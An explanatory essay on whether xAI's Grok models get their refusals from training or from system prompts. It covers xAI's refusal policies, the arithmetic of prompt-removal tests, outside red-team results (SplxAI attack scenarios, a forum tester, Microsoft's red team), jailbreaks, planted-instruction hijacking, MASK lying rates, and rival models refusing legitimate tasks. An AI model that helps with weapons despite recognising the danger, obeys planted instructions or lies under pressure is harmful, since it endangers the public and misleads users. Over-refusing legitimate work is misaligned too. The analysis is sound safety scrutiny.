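# Permissive post-training for Grok and the safety burden on its system prompts

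## Where a chatbot's refusals come from

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok family of large language models and the chatbot of the same name that runs on them. The public uses Grok through xAI's apps and the social network X. Businesses use it through an API, which lets their software send requests directly to the model. Musk promotes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", a phrase Axios' *Scoop* quoted again at a launch in July 2026, and xAI wants it to refuse less than rival assistants do.

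Critics of that aim argue that if training gives a model only a weak habit of refusing, its safety has to come from somewhere else. In Grok's case, they say, it comes largely from written instructions that xAI places before each conversation. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how a chatbot comes to refuse requests.

xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are names for the same company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to AgentWiki. By July the business was calling itself SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Much of the press still calls it xAI.

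### How training produces a refusal

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The chatbot builds its reply by using these probabilities to pick one token after another. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever the model tends to do before anyone gives it instructions therefore comes from its weights.

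Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists the sources of Grok 4's text as the public internet, outside suppliers, users and contractors, and xAI's own generated data. (A model card is a developer's published report on a model's training, tests and safeguards.) A pretrained model continues text and does little else. It has no settled habit of refusing, so if it is given the opening lines of a poisoning manual, it will tend to write the next ones.

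In supervised fine-tuning, a model is trained on example conversations that contain the kind of answers the developer wants. If enough examples show an assistant declining dangerous requests, the model will probably decline similar ones. Another model can write the examples. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that xAI had the previous model, Grok 4.5, regenerate the examples for Grok 4.6, then used automated checks to remove the bad ones. Unless the checks catch them, the older model's habits can pass to its successor this way, including how readily it refuses.

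In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of imitating example answers, a scoring process rates them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. xAI lists three kinds of score for Grok 4: human feedback, "verifiable rewards" (where a program can check, say, that a sum is right or that code runs) and grading by another model. Rewarding the model for declining to help with a nerve agent makes it refuse more often, while penalising refusals across the board makes it refuse less often, perhaps even in cases where the developer wanted it to refuse.

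Post-training consists mostly of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Much of the dispute about Grok arises because developers use the same post-training examples and scores to reduce over-refusal, which means declining harmless or legitimate requests, and to teach the model to refuse harmful ones. A developer can pursue both aims at once, but it has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of request apart. Training that crudely discourages refusal may also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

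Refusals matter because chatbots can often provide dangerous information. xAI filtered Grok 4's training data for quality and safety, but with safeguards off, the model correctly answered 60% of the text questions in a practical virology test through the API and 71% in the web version. Human experts score 22.1%, according to the model card.

### The weights, the system prompt and the input filter

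A trained refusal is one that a model makes because of its post-training alone, with no safety instructions or filter in place. The behavior is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it.

A refusal can also come from the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The model processes this text together with the user's message, so the text changes the probabilities of the reply without changing the model's weights. A developer can rewrite it in minutes, while retraining takes far longer. xAI included its refusal policy, the written rule on which requests Grok must decline, in Grok 4's system prompt and found that this greatly reduced harmful answers. A prompted refusal is one that occurs only when such instructions are present.

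xAI writes and publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps. API customers can supply their own, though xAI later began inserting a fixed block of safety instructions, called the safety prefix, before the customer's text.

Refusals that rely on a system prompt still depend on training, because the model must have learned to follow instructions. xAI credits the success of its policy to Grok 4's skill at following instructions. A developer can also train a model on conversations that already contain the policy. The model then learns how to apply the policy, but may do so only when the prompt includes it. A model that rarely refuses without the prompt may therefore still have had safety training.

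The remaining safeguard is an input filter, a separate model that reads a request before Grok answers and blocks certain kinds. For Grok 4, the filters covered biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI aimed the weapons filters narrowly at requests for detailed help with critical steps, so a student's question about how a nerve agent affects the body should pass. Hacking had no filter of its own. In August 2025, xAI judged that the refusal policy was enough there because models were still well behind human professionals at carrying out a whole attack.

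Suppose a user asks Grok for instructions for making a nerve agent. A filter checks the message before Grok receives it. If the filter classifies the message as a request for help with chemical weapons, it blocks the message, and the user gets a short notice, not written by Grok, saying that Grok can't help with that.

Suppose the user words the request less plainly and the filter lets it through. Grok receives one long text, with the system prompt and its refusal policy at the top and the user's message below. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working before it replies. xAI saw it go through the policy in that working and then decline, as it does in this example.

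In the final case, the user sends the same message again, but the system prompt no longer contains the policy. Without an instruction to refuse in the input, a refusal can only come from the weights. Grok will refuse a third time if its post-training included enough cases of this kind, and will answer otherwise.

These three refusals can look the same to a user, and a test score may not distinguish them either. xAI reported an answer rate of 0.00 for Grok 4 on plainly harmful requests, both on the API and on the web. The answer rate is the share of requests that should be refused but are answered, so lower is safer. That figure is for the products customers used, which had the policy in place. The model card gives no matching figure for the model without the policy.

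Separating trained refusals from prompted ones requires a prompt-removal test, which compares the same model on the same requests with and without its safety instructions. In an invented example, a model with its filters off throughout gets 100 requests that it ought to refuse. It answers 2 with the instructions and 40 without them, so 60 refusals are trained, 38 are prompted, and 2 requests get through either way. If *a* is the answer rate with the instructions and *b* the rate without them, trained refusals make up 1 − *b* of the requests and prompted refusals make up *b* − *a*. This calculation assumes that adding the instructions never turns a refusal into an answer, which is reasonable for most requests but not guaranteed for each one.

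xAI can run this test whenever it likes. Outsiders can run it only where their requests reach the model without a safety prefix or a filter in the way, so a good deal depends on what the company chooses to publish.

### The Grok models

Most of the dates below are when each model reached the API, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*. The notes don't list Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and faster variant of Grok 4, or the standard version of Grok 4.1. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) dates the standard Grok 4.1 to November 2025.

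- Grok 3: 3 April 2025
- Grok 4: 9 July 2025
- Grok 4 Fast: September 2025
- Grok 4.1: November 2025, with a Fast version on the API from 19 November
- Grok 4.20: 10 March 2026 (despite the number, it came before Grok 4.5)
- Grok 4.5: 8 July 2026
- Grok 4.6: 12 August 2026
- Grok 4.7: 21 September 2026

These versions differ substantially. With Grok 4.5, xAI began to pitch Grok less as a chatbot for the public and more as a tool for coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes its safeguards as an "entirely new safeguard stack". A result for Grok 4 from the summer of 2025 may therefore be poor evidence about the model xAI was selling a year later, so every finding about Grok's refusals should be reported with the model version and date.

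Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 6 December 2026. Musk said on 10 November that it had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and that xAI had extensively revised the fine-tuning data (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). By the end of the month several variants were reportedly in beta testing through Grok Bot, xAI's agent product, but Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) found no public model name, price or release date. A rumour then put the release on 9 December, based, according to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), on a faint figure 9 in the corner of a teaser image. Musk's own forecasts are not much more reliable. In December 2025 he said Grok 4.20 would be released in three or four weeks, but it reached the API in March.

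### The argument in four premises

The critics' case against Grok's design comes down to four claims.

1. **xAI wants an assistant that refuses less.** It would count against this if xAI's stated aims and written rules asked Grok to refuse about as much as other assistants do.
2. **Pursuing that aim leaves trained refusal weak.** It would count against this if a Grok model built to be permissive still refused most harmful requests in a prompt-removal test, or if any weakness turned out to have another cause.
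3. **The prompt must supply what the weights lack.** It would count against this if Grok's answer rate hardly rose when xAI took the safety instructions away, or if filters made up the shortfall instead.
4. **A prompt is a less dependable carrier of safety than training.** It would count against this if prompted refusals stood up to attacks, editing mistakes and changes of product as well as trained refusals do.

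If Grok relies on its prompt, and prompts fail more easily than training, then Grok is less safe than it looks, whatever the reason for the reliance. But evidence of that reliance would not by itself show that the wish for a less restrictive assistant caused it. A company that wants its assistant to be as cautious as anyone else's might still leave refusals to the prompt because it is in a hurry, or because a paragraph of text is easier to correct than a model.

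## What xAI means by a truth-seeking, less restrictive assistant

The critics' first premise is that xAI wants an assistant that refuses less. People use "less restrictive" to mean several different things. An assistant might state unwelcome facts, such as a crime statistic that embarrasses a political party. It might take a politically incorrect tone and mock or insult people. It might write erotic stories or draw nude pictures. Or it might help people do harm, such as by explaining how to build a bomb to someone who means to use it. A company can want some of these without the others, and the critics' argument is mainly about help with harm.

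### What xAI has asked for

xAI has wanted Grok to refuse less than other assistants since it announced the chatbot in November 2023. It promised then that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X’s AI Tool Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ Rival to ChatGPT*, but didn't explain which questions counted as spicy. xAI also set a limit in the same announcement by committing to develop safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use", as CryptoSlate reported.

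Truth-seeking became the more prominent theme later. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that being "maximally truth-seeking" was probably what mattered most for AI safety, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night*. He added that developers could "instill the right values" in a model, such as being truthful and honorable (TheWrap, *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*). In the risk framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) gave its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". A week later Musk used the phrase again to set Grok 4.5 apart from its competitors, Axios reported.

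xAI's tests give a better idea of what it means by truth-seeking. One of them measures political bias with pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compares the two answers and scores the difference in sentiment from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). xAI reported an average of 0.36 for Grok 4. The following month it reported 0.79 for Grok 4 Fast, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

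xAI measures honesty with MASK, a set of questions that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Grok 4 lied on 43% of them, and Grok 4 Fast lied on 63% when it answered without reasoning first. The second figure is above the 50% limit that xAI (2025) had set for releasing a model in its August 2025 risk framework. Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of a modified version of the test, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI has evidently had mixed success with its headline goal. These scores don't settle the dispute about refusals, because neither test is about harmful requests. A model could get a perfect score on both whether it refused every question about explosives or answered them all.

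An assistant that declines to discuss a contested statistic does little to seek the truth, so anyone who takes truth-seeking seriously will want fewer refusals on controversial subjects. The goal has much less bearing on requests for help with crimes. A recipe for a nerve agent can be correct, and a model that declines to give one hasn't said anything false. Musk's claim that truth-seeking is the key to safety therefore can't settle which requests a model should refuse, though it may be a reasonable view about models that deceive people.

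xAI has sought an irreverent tone as well, at least some of the time. One line in Grok's system prompt in July 2025 told the chatbot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noted that xAI quoted this line in its own account of why Grok had begun to produce antisemitic posts, and that it did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. So xAI wrote the instruction, used it and then blamed it.

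xAI has been just as open about adult content. SpaceX's IPO filing describes modes "designed to generate" more candid or irreverent output, and names a "Spicy" mode in the image generator Grok Imagine and an "Unhinged" voice mode. Musk said in March 2026 that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Because such filings have to list whatever might go wrong, this one is better evidence that xAI built these modes on purpose than that they are dangerous. However, regulators were by then investigating allegations that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. For text, xAI lets businesses that build on Grok 4 Fast forbid adult content in their own instructions, which implies that the model may otherwise produce it.

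xAI has, however, consistently said that it doesn't want Grok to help with harmful acts. In the first draft of its risk framework, from February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it trains Grok to "robustly refuse" to assist with "highly injurious malicious use". Six months later, it listed willingness to facilitate serious crime among the "undesirable behaviors" of earlier Grok models.

With Grok 4.5, xAI also began to describe fewer restrictions in more businesslike terms. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as "non-intrusive". In it, the company promises not to restrict "any legitimate use case", including AI research and hardening critical infrastructure, and never to "silently downgrade" a customer to a less capable model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeats the promise about downgrades and labels the scores of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable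 5, "with fallback".

Legitimate work of this kind can look a lot like harmful work. A security engineer testing a company's network needs many of the same techniques as someone breaking into it. In CyberGym, a test SpaceXAI ran, a model must reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused every task and scored zero. SpaceXAI ran Grok with its standard safeguards off, however, so the result shows what Grok can do, not what a customer could get it to do. A fairer comparison of permissiveness comes from 29 AI development tasks, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two and GPT-5.5 refused one. SpaceXAI plainly regards refusals like these as a product defect.

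Premise 1 is therefore true of facts, tone, adult content and professional work that could be misused, but not of help with crime, at least under xAI's stated policy.

### The refusal policy

Since August 2025, xAI has published several slightly different versions of its rule on harmful requests. Under the Grok 4 version, the model should decline requests that show "clear intent to engage in activities that threaten severe, imminent harm to others". xAI's examples were violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking, with particular emphasis on cyber weapons and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

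This wording makes the rule narrow. It doesn't cover a user who might have bad intentions but hasn't shown them, or one who plans something minor or far off. It also excludes self-harm, which xAI handled through an input filter, because the harm has to fall on others. Fraud is an odd example because it is often neither severe nor imminent, which suggests that xAI didn't mean the wording to be read like a statute.

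xAI's reason for requiring clear intent is that a model sees very little of a user's situation and often can't tell malice from "mere curiosity". That is a fair point. Most people who ask how a poison works are students, novelists or worried parents, and a model that treats them all as poisoners will be wrong nearly every time. The cost is that a poisoner who keeps quiet about his plans gets the same benefit of the doubt.

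The September 2025 card for Grok 4 Fast has the most concrete version, a list of twelve prohibited activities. They fall into four groups:

- **Children:** making or distributing child sexual abuse material, sexual exploitation, and enticing or soliciting children.
- **Violence and weapons:** violent crime or terrorism, making or distributing weapons or explosives, CBRN weapons, and damage to physical infrastructure in critical sectors.
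- **Computers:** unlawful hacking, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), cyber attacks such as ransomware, and disruption of critical digital infrastructure.
- **Drugs:** producing or distributing substances in Schedule I, the US government's most restricted class.

Even here, xAI tells the model to decline only when a user clearly intends to do one of the things on the list. The list omits hate speech, political disinformation and pornography involving adults, which fits what Musk and xAI have said about tone and adult content. It also omits fraud, except where it overlaps with social engineering.

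By November, xAI had changed its refusal rule from one based on severe harm to one based on breaking the law. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the model decline when a user shows "a clear intent to violate the law", but warns against "over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, uses nearly the same words. Read literally, the newer rule means Grok should refuse to help someone shoplift, which is illegal but threatens nobody with severe harm, whereas under the older rule it could help. Grok could also help with a severely harmful but legal scheme under the newer rule, which the older one would have had it refuse. Neither card specifies whose law applies.

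I doubt the change made much difference in practice.

 xAI measured Grok 4.1 against the same set of harmful requests it had written for Grok 4, and did so again with Grok 4.20. If the company had really moved the line, it would have needed new test questions on either side of it. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI combined the two ideas and had the model refuse requests that show clear intent "to cause severe harm or engage in criminal activity".

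xAI's risk frameworks, which set out how it manages the most serious dangers from its models, contain a similar rule and a stricter one. In August 2025 xAI called the first its "basic refusal policy", under which Grok should decline when a user clearly intends "criminal activity which poses risks of severe harm to others". Stricter safeguards applied, whatever the user's intent, to any request with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of leading to mass violence, weapons of mass destruction or a major attack on critical infrastructure. xAI was mainly concerned with events that might kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion in damage.

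xAI listed the kinds of detailed help with biological and chemical weapons that its filters were to block: planning a weapon, getting around supply controls, obtaining or making the materials, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory work. xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions in these fields.

xAI allowed two exceptions: it might answer vetted users, such as safety auditors or large companies under contract, and it might give anyone information that was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. The second exception fits poorly with the document's warning that AI could speed up weapons development by compiling knowledge automatically. A model can do this using only public facts, and it would be unwise to give out the compiled set even though any single fact in it would be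 reasonable to share.

xAI (2025) kept the basic policy and both exceptions when it reissued the framework in December to comply with a new California law. The main change was to the definition of catastrophe, which now followed the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The June 2026 revision went further, broadening the basic rule and, on paper, narrowing the stricter safeguards. The basic rule now covers "criminal or dual-use activity" and no longer mentions severe harm. Dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications, so on a literal reading Grok should turn away vaccine researchers. Just two weeks later, SpaceXAI promised to protect legitimate uses, so that reading is almost certainly wrong. xAI now ties the stricter safeguards to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread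 weapons of mass destruction, whereas earlier versions required only a foreseeable risk. The passage on these weapons no longer contains the exception for public information.

### The policy applied to three requests

Suppose a user writes that he is going to break his neighbour's legs on Friday and asks how to avoid getting caught. Grok should refuse under every version of the policy, because the intent is explicit, the harm is severe and imminent, and the act is a violent crime.

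Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and gives no reason. Under the basic policy, Grok answers because nothing in the question shows an intent to hurt anyone. The answer is also useful to anyone who cleans a bathroom. If the user instead asks how to make a precursor of a nerve agent, again without a reason, the subject alone is enough to trigger the filter under the 2025 frameworks. The case is a little less clear under the 2026 text, but Grok should still refuse, because xAI gives help with the synthesis of chemical warfare agents as its example of a request that calls for the stricter safeguards.

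The harder chemistry questions fall between these two. xAI doesn't class a question about what makes a certain fertiliser explode as a chemical weapons question, so the 2025 filters don't cover it. Unless the user asks for something like step-by-step instructions for mass violence, Grok's response depends on whether it detects a clear intent, which a careful bomb-maker won't reveal.

Suppose a novelist with no criminal intent asks Grok for a scene in which one character beats another to death. The policy gives Grok no reason to refuse, however bloody the scene. SpaceXAI also uses system prompts to steer Grok 4.5 away from over-refusing hypothetical discussions. But a copy of a prompt for a multi-agent version of Grok, posted online by elifuzz, includes an instruction not to give "overly realistic or specific assistance with criminal activity" in role-play or hypotheticals. If the murderer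 builds a bomb, Grok can describe his shaking hands and the smell of the workshop, but it should leave out working instructions.

### Narrow refusal and weak refusal

A refusal policy is narrow if it covers few requests. Refusal is weakly trained if the model, relying on its weights alone, often answers requests the policy covers. People easily confuse the two because both produce an assistant that refuses less, but a developer can have either without the other.

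A model that refuses more requests can still help with more crimes. In an invented example, two developers' models each receive the same 1,000 sensitive requests, of which 100 are plainly criminal. Developer A has a narrow policy that covers only those 100, and its model refuses 99 of them. Developer B has a broad policy that covers 300 requests, including the same 100, but its model is poorly trained and refuses only 180 of the 300, including 60 of the criminal ones. B's model refuses almost twice as often as A's and will seem more cautious to most users, but it helps with 40 of the criminal requests, while A's helps with one.

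xAI's stated aim is to be in A's position. The critics' argument needs it to be closer to B's on the requests that matter, with a model that would answer many plainly criminal requests if nobody put the policy in its prompt. Nothing in the aim itself implies this. A narrow rule might even be easier to train well, since the cases it covers are the most blatant ones and a developer can concentrate on them.

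There are still reasons to suspect a connection. A rule based on intent is harder to learn than a rule based on subject, because the model has to judge what a person means to do from a few lines of text. Training against over-refusal may also weaken refusals that were right. And xAI admitted in August 2025 that Grok's predecessors would facilitate serious crime, so their refusals were weak by the company's own standard. The admission doesn't show whether the older models answered because xAI had trained them to be permissive or because it had not yet put much work into refusals of any kind.

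Some critics may think the rule is too narrow, and that Grok should refuse suspicious chemistry questions as well as requests from users who admit they are planning to harm someone. That is a reasonable objection to the rule itself. Moving refusals from the prompt into the weights would not address it, since a model trained perfectly on xAI's policy would still give the benefit of the doubt to a poisoner who didn't state their intent.

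The distinction also affects how to read xAI's test results. An answer rate covers only the requests that a developer thinks its model should refuse, so a company with a narrow refusal policy can report a rate near zero while its model answers many requests that a rival would decline. xAI built the Grok 4 test from requests with clear criminal intent, which are the easiest to recognise. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI used requests whose intent ranged "from clear to well-hidden", which made the test harder and closer to how people hiding their intent would ask.

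## How much Grok refused without safety instructions

The critics' second premise is that xAI trained Grok only weakly to refuse requests because it wanted a less restrictive assistant. Testing Grok without its system prompt can show whether its trained refusals are weak, but not why.

### The prompt-removal test

In a prompt-removal test, the tester removes only the safety instructions and keeps the filters, settings and grading method fixed. If the answer rate is A0 without the instructions and A1 with them (*b* and *a* in the earlier example), the instructions lower the answer rate by A0 − A1.

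Both numbers depend on which requests the tester chooses. Suppose a hypothetical model receives 500 plainly worded harmful requests and answers 100 without its instructions and 5 with them. A0 is then 20%, A1 is 1%, and the prompt contributes 19 percentage points. The tester then rewrites the same requests as attacks designed to get around the model's refusals. With the same weights, the model now answers 450 without the instructions and 50 with them, so A0 is 90%, A1 is 10%, and the prompt contributes 80 points. Someone who saw only the second set of results might think the model had hardly any training in refusal, though it declines 80% of the plain requests without the instructions.

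Failures with the instructions in place are also evidence of how the model behaves without them, because A0 should be at least as high as A1. If a finished product readily gives out dangerous information, the underlying model would probably be no safer on its own.

### Grok 3 and the February 2025 draft

The first widely read complaints about Grok 3 came in February 2025, within about a week of its public release. According to VentureBeat, Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, wrote on X that the chatbot had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, along with lists of suppliers. The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’* collected similar posts from other users about illegal drugs, homemade firearms and assassination plans. It also noted complaints from January, before Grok 3 came out, that Grok would explain how to make explosives.

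The posts can't show how often Grok refused, because they didn't include a count of refusals and people are far more likely to share an alarming answer than a refusal. At least one of the users had also relied on a jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's safeguards. OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025) classed the affair as an incident and not just a hazard, because the instructions had already reached users. But that entry draws on press coverage and adds no new test.

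These users were also talking to the finished app, with its system prompt in place. Their posts suggest that the app failed to refuse some very serious requests, and the model without the prompt would presumably have failed to refuse them too.

xAI reacted quickly. Ekenstam soon reported that the company had added guardrails, that the "triggers" seemed to be working and that some of them were still possible to get around. A repair within days points to a filter or an edited prompt, not to retraining.

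In the same month, xAI published the draft risk framework with its line about training Grok to "robustly refuse" highly injurious requests. The line wasn't quite false, despite the Grok 3 posts, because xAI defined "Grok" in the draft as future systems "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3. xAI also listed refusal training among the safeguards it "may potentially utilize", along with filters and a technique for interrupting the internal activity behind dangerous outputs. It hadn't settled the limits it would hold models to, and wrote most of them as "X%" with an example in brackets.

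The promise therefore described a plan, although it was worded in the present tense. It is not evidence that any Grok model on sale in early 2025 had received thorough refusal training, and it may never have applied to Grok 4, which xAI could well have been developing by then.

### Outside tests of Grok 4 at launch

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out a week later. The card followed on 20 August. In the six weeks between, anyone who wanted to know how the model handled harmful requests had to rely on outsiders.

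One of them was a self-described safety tester who posted *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The tester tried Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July, deliberately avoiding sophisticated attacks, and described seven requests about weapons, drugs, extremist propaganda and suicide, all of which Grok answered. In several cases it answered even though the visible summary of its reasoning described the request as dangerous or illegal.

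The most useful detail in the post is that Grok 4 recognised the danger and didn't decline. We would expect this if xAI had done little refusal training, or had trained the model to refuse only when its prompt included a policy requiring it. Still, seven requests from one person are a very small sample. The tester mentions a $30 price, so they were probably using the consumer app with whatever system prompt xAI had at the time.

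The security company SplxAI ran something much closer to a prompt-removal test. Its article *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (14 July 2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios under three conditions: no system prompt, a basic one and a "hardened" one. The basic prompt was for a financial chatbot and was meant to resemble what an ordinary software company would write. SplxAI sells the tool that produced the hardened prompt and advertises it in the article, so it had a commercial interest in Grok scoring low without a prompt and high with the hardened one.

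Each score is the percentage of attacks the model withstood. Security covers failures such as leaking data and obeying hostile instructions, safety covers harmful content, and business alignment covers staying within the role a company has given the chatbot.

| Model and prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
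| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

On the safety attacks, Grok 4's A0 was 99.6% and its A1 with the basic prompt was 1.2%, so the prompt accounted for a drop of about 98 percentage points. Taken at face value, these results mean that nearly all of Grok 4's resistance to these attacks came from a short prompt and almost none from its weights.

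Two features of the tests limit what this result shows. Every request was an attack, so the result resembles the second half of the invented example and gives no A0 for plain requests. Some tests were also impossible to pass without a system prompt. Both models scored zero on the business tests, presumably because a chatbot can't stay within a role it hasn't been given. That problem can't explain the whole safety result, since GPT-4o passed some of the safety tests without a prompt.

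The basic prompt may also have worked partly by narrowing the subject. A chatbot instructed to discuss only finance can turn down a question about explosives because it is off topic, without applying any safety rule. If that happened often, the 98 points overstate what a safety policy would contribute to a general assistant. The hardened prompt's perfect safety score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because SplxAI's tool rewrites a prompt after each failure and retests it on the same attacks until the model resists them.

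The comparison with other models only partly supports the critics. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier, failed 82% of the safety attacks without a system prompt. Grok did worse, by about 18 points on safety and 33 on security. A month after these tests, SPLX ran over 1,000 attacks against OpenAI's newest model. Its *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) called the model's default safety "shockingly low" and reported that a basic system prompt improved it greatly. Very low scores without a system prompt in this kind of test are therefore not unique to Grok or to companies that want a permissive assistant.

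### Microsoft's assessment

Microsoft tests models from many developers before selling access to them through its Azure cloud service. In August 2025 it held Grok 4 back from a full launch and offered it to selected customers in a private preview. In *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, Çıtak (2025) relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had got "ugly" results.

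Microsoft later put the model on general sale, with its own content filter switched on by default. It had first spent a month working with xAI on "responsible design", according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft still warned customers on the model's catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025), that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way. It had found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and it advised customers to use the content filter as well as safety messages in the system prompt.

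The finding deserves some weight because companies rarely warn people about products they are trying to sell, although the advice also promotes another Microsoft product. Unlike SplxAI's test, it is a judgement comparing many models. But Microsoft didn't give a sample size or say whether Grok had a system prompt during the tests, so nobody can convert the finding into an A0 or an A1.

It may also confuse a model that is meant to refuse few kinds of request with one that often fails to refuse when it should. The page says Grok 4 may produce explicit content more readily than other models. xAI treats adult content as a feature, so a tester who counts it as harm will mark Grok down for doing what xAI intended. The jailbreak scores are better evidence of weak refusal, since a jailbreak succeeds when a model gives an answer it was supposed to refuse.

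### What xAI disclosed in August

The strongest evidence about the older models comes from the Grok 4 model card, where xAI admitted their "willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". The company added that outsiders could hijack the models by planting instructions in material they read. It gave no figures and named no versions, but Grok 3 was the generation immediately before Grok 4, and a company has good reason to play down such a fault. The admission and the users' posts from February make it reasonable to conclude that Grok 3's trained refusals were weak, but they don't show how weak.

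According to the card, Grok 4 itself also refused "far more" harmful requests when its prompt included the refusal policy. xAI saw the same effect on AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks for models that act as agents. xAI must therefore have tested the model with and without the policy, but it published only the results with the policy in place, including the 0.00 for plain requests.

Since A1 is practically zero, A0 − A1 almost equals A0, the missing figure for how often Grok 4 answered without the prompt. "Far more" would be a strange description of an improvement from 2% to nothing, but it would suit a fall from 30% or from 90% equally well. xAI's own comparison therefore implies that Grok 4 answered a substantial share of plainly criminal requests without the prompt. Because these requests were not attacks, the comparison fills part of the gap that SplxAI's test left open.

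### How far the Grok 4 results can be trusted

Leaving the system prompt blank may not remove every hidden instruction. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a coding model released in August, says that xAI put a safety prefix into every evaluation and production deployment. If xAI already did something similar for Grok 4 in July, SplxAI's test without a system prompt actually included one. A hidden prefix or an input filter would make a model look safer than its weights are, so neither can explain a score close to zero, but both would matter a great deal if an outsider reported a good score.

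A bigger problem is that the tests used different requests, so their results can't be combined. The difference between SplxAI's 99.6% without a prompt and xAI's 0.00 with one can't be attributed to xAI's policy, because SplxAI used attacks and its own financial prompt, while xAI used plain requests and a general refusal policy. The Grok 4 card describes xAI's test as covering thousands of requests in six languages, but three months later xAI disclosed that an error in its settings had limited the test to the English ones.

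Automatic graders make mistakes as well. xAI used a second model to judge whether each reply was a refusal, which is the only practical way to score thousands of them. Suppose such a grader misses a share *m* of the real answers and wrongly counts a share *f* of the refusals as answers. A true answer rate A then appears as

A(1 − *m*) + (1 − A)*f*

and the measured contribution of the prompt is

(A0 − A1)(1 − *m* − *f*).

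If *m* is 5% and *f* is 3%, a true contribution of 50 points shows up as 46. Grading errors that are the same in both conditions therefore shrink the measured effect of a prompt and can't create one. They do distort a single rate near zero, where a few refusals misread as answers could outnumber the real ones. The errors might also differ between conditions, for instance if a chatbot's stock refusal is easier to recognise than a long reply full of warnings. But that difference would hardly be large enough to produce a gap of 98 points.

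xAI also changed Grok 4 while people were testing it. On 15 July the LessWrong author noticed that simple filters had begun to block some requests about chemical and biological weapons and self-harm, though not the requests described in the post. xAI's model card of 20 August describes a product with a refusal policy in its prompt, a warning against jailbreaks, and filters on every version. The company hasn't disclosed whether it also retrained the model in those weeks. The July tests and the August card could both be accurate but describe rather different products, so the July results may not describe Grok 4 in the autumn, and the card doesn't show that the July testers were wrong.

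There is good evidence that Grok 4 was weakly trained to refuse at launch. An individual tester, a security company and Microsoft reached compatible conclusions by different methods, and xAI's own comparison is consistent with them. Without safety instructions, the model seems to have refused almost nothing under attack. It also handled plain requests badly enough that xAI noticed a large improvement when it added a prompt, but its actual failure rate on these could be almost anywhere from moderate to very high. The August version was probably weakly trained to refuse too, though the only published evidence for this is xAI's comparison and Microsoft's warning.

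### Later models

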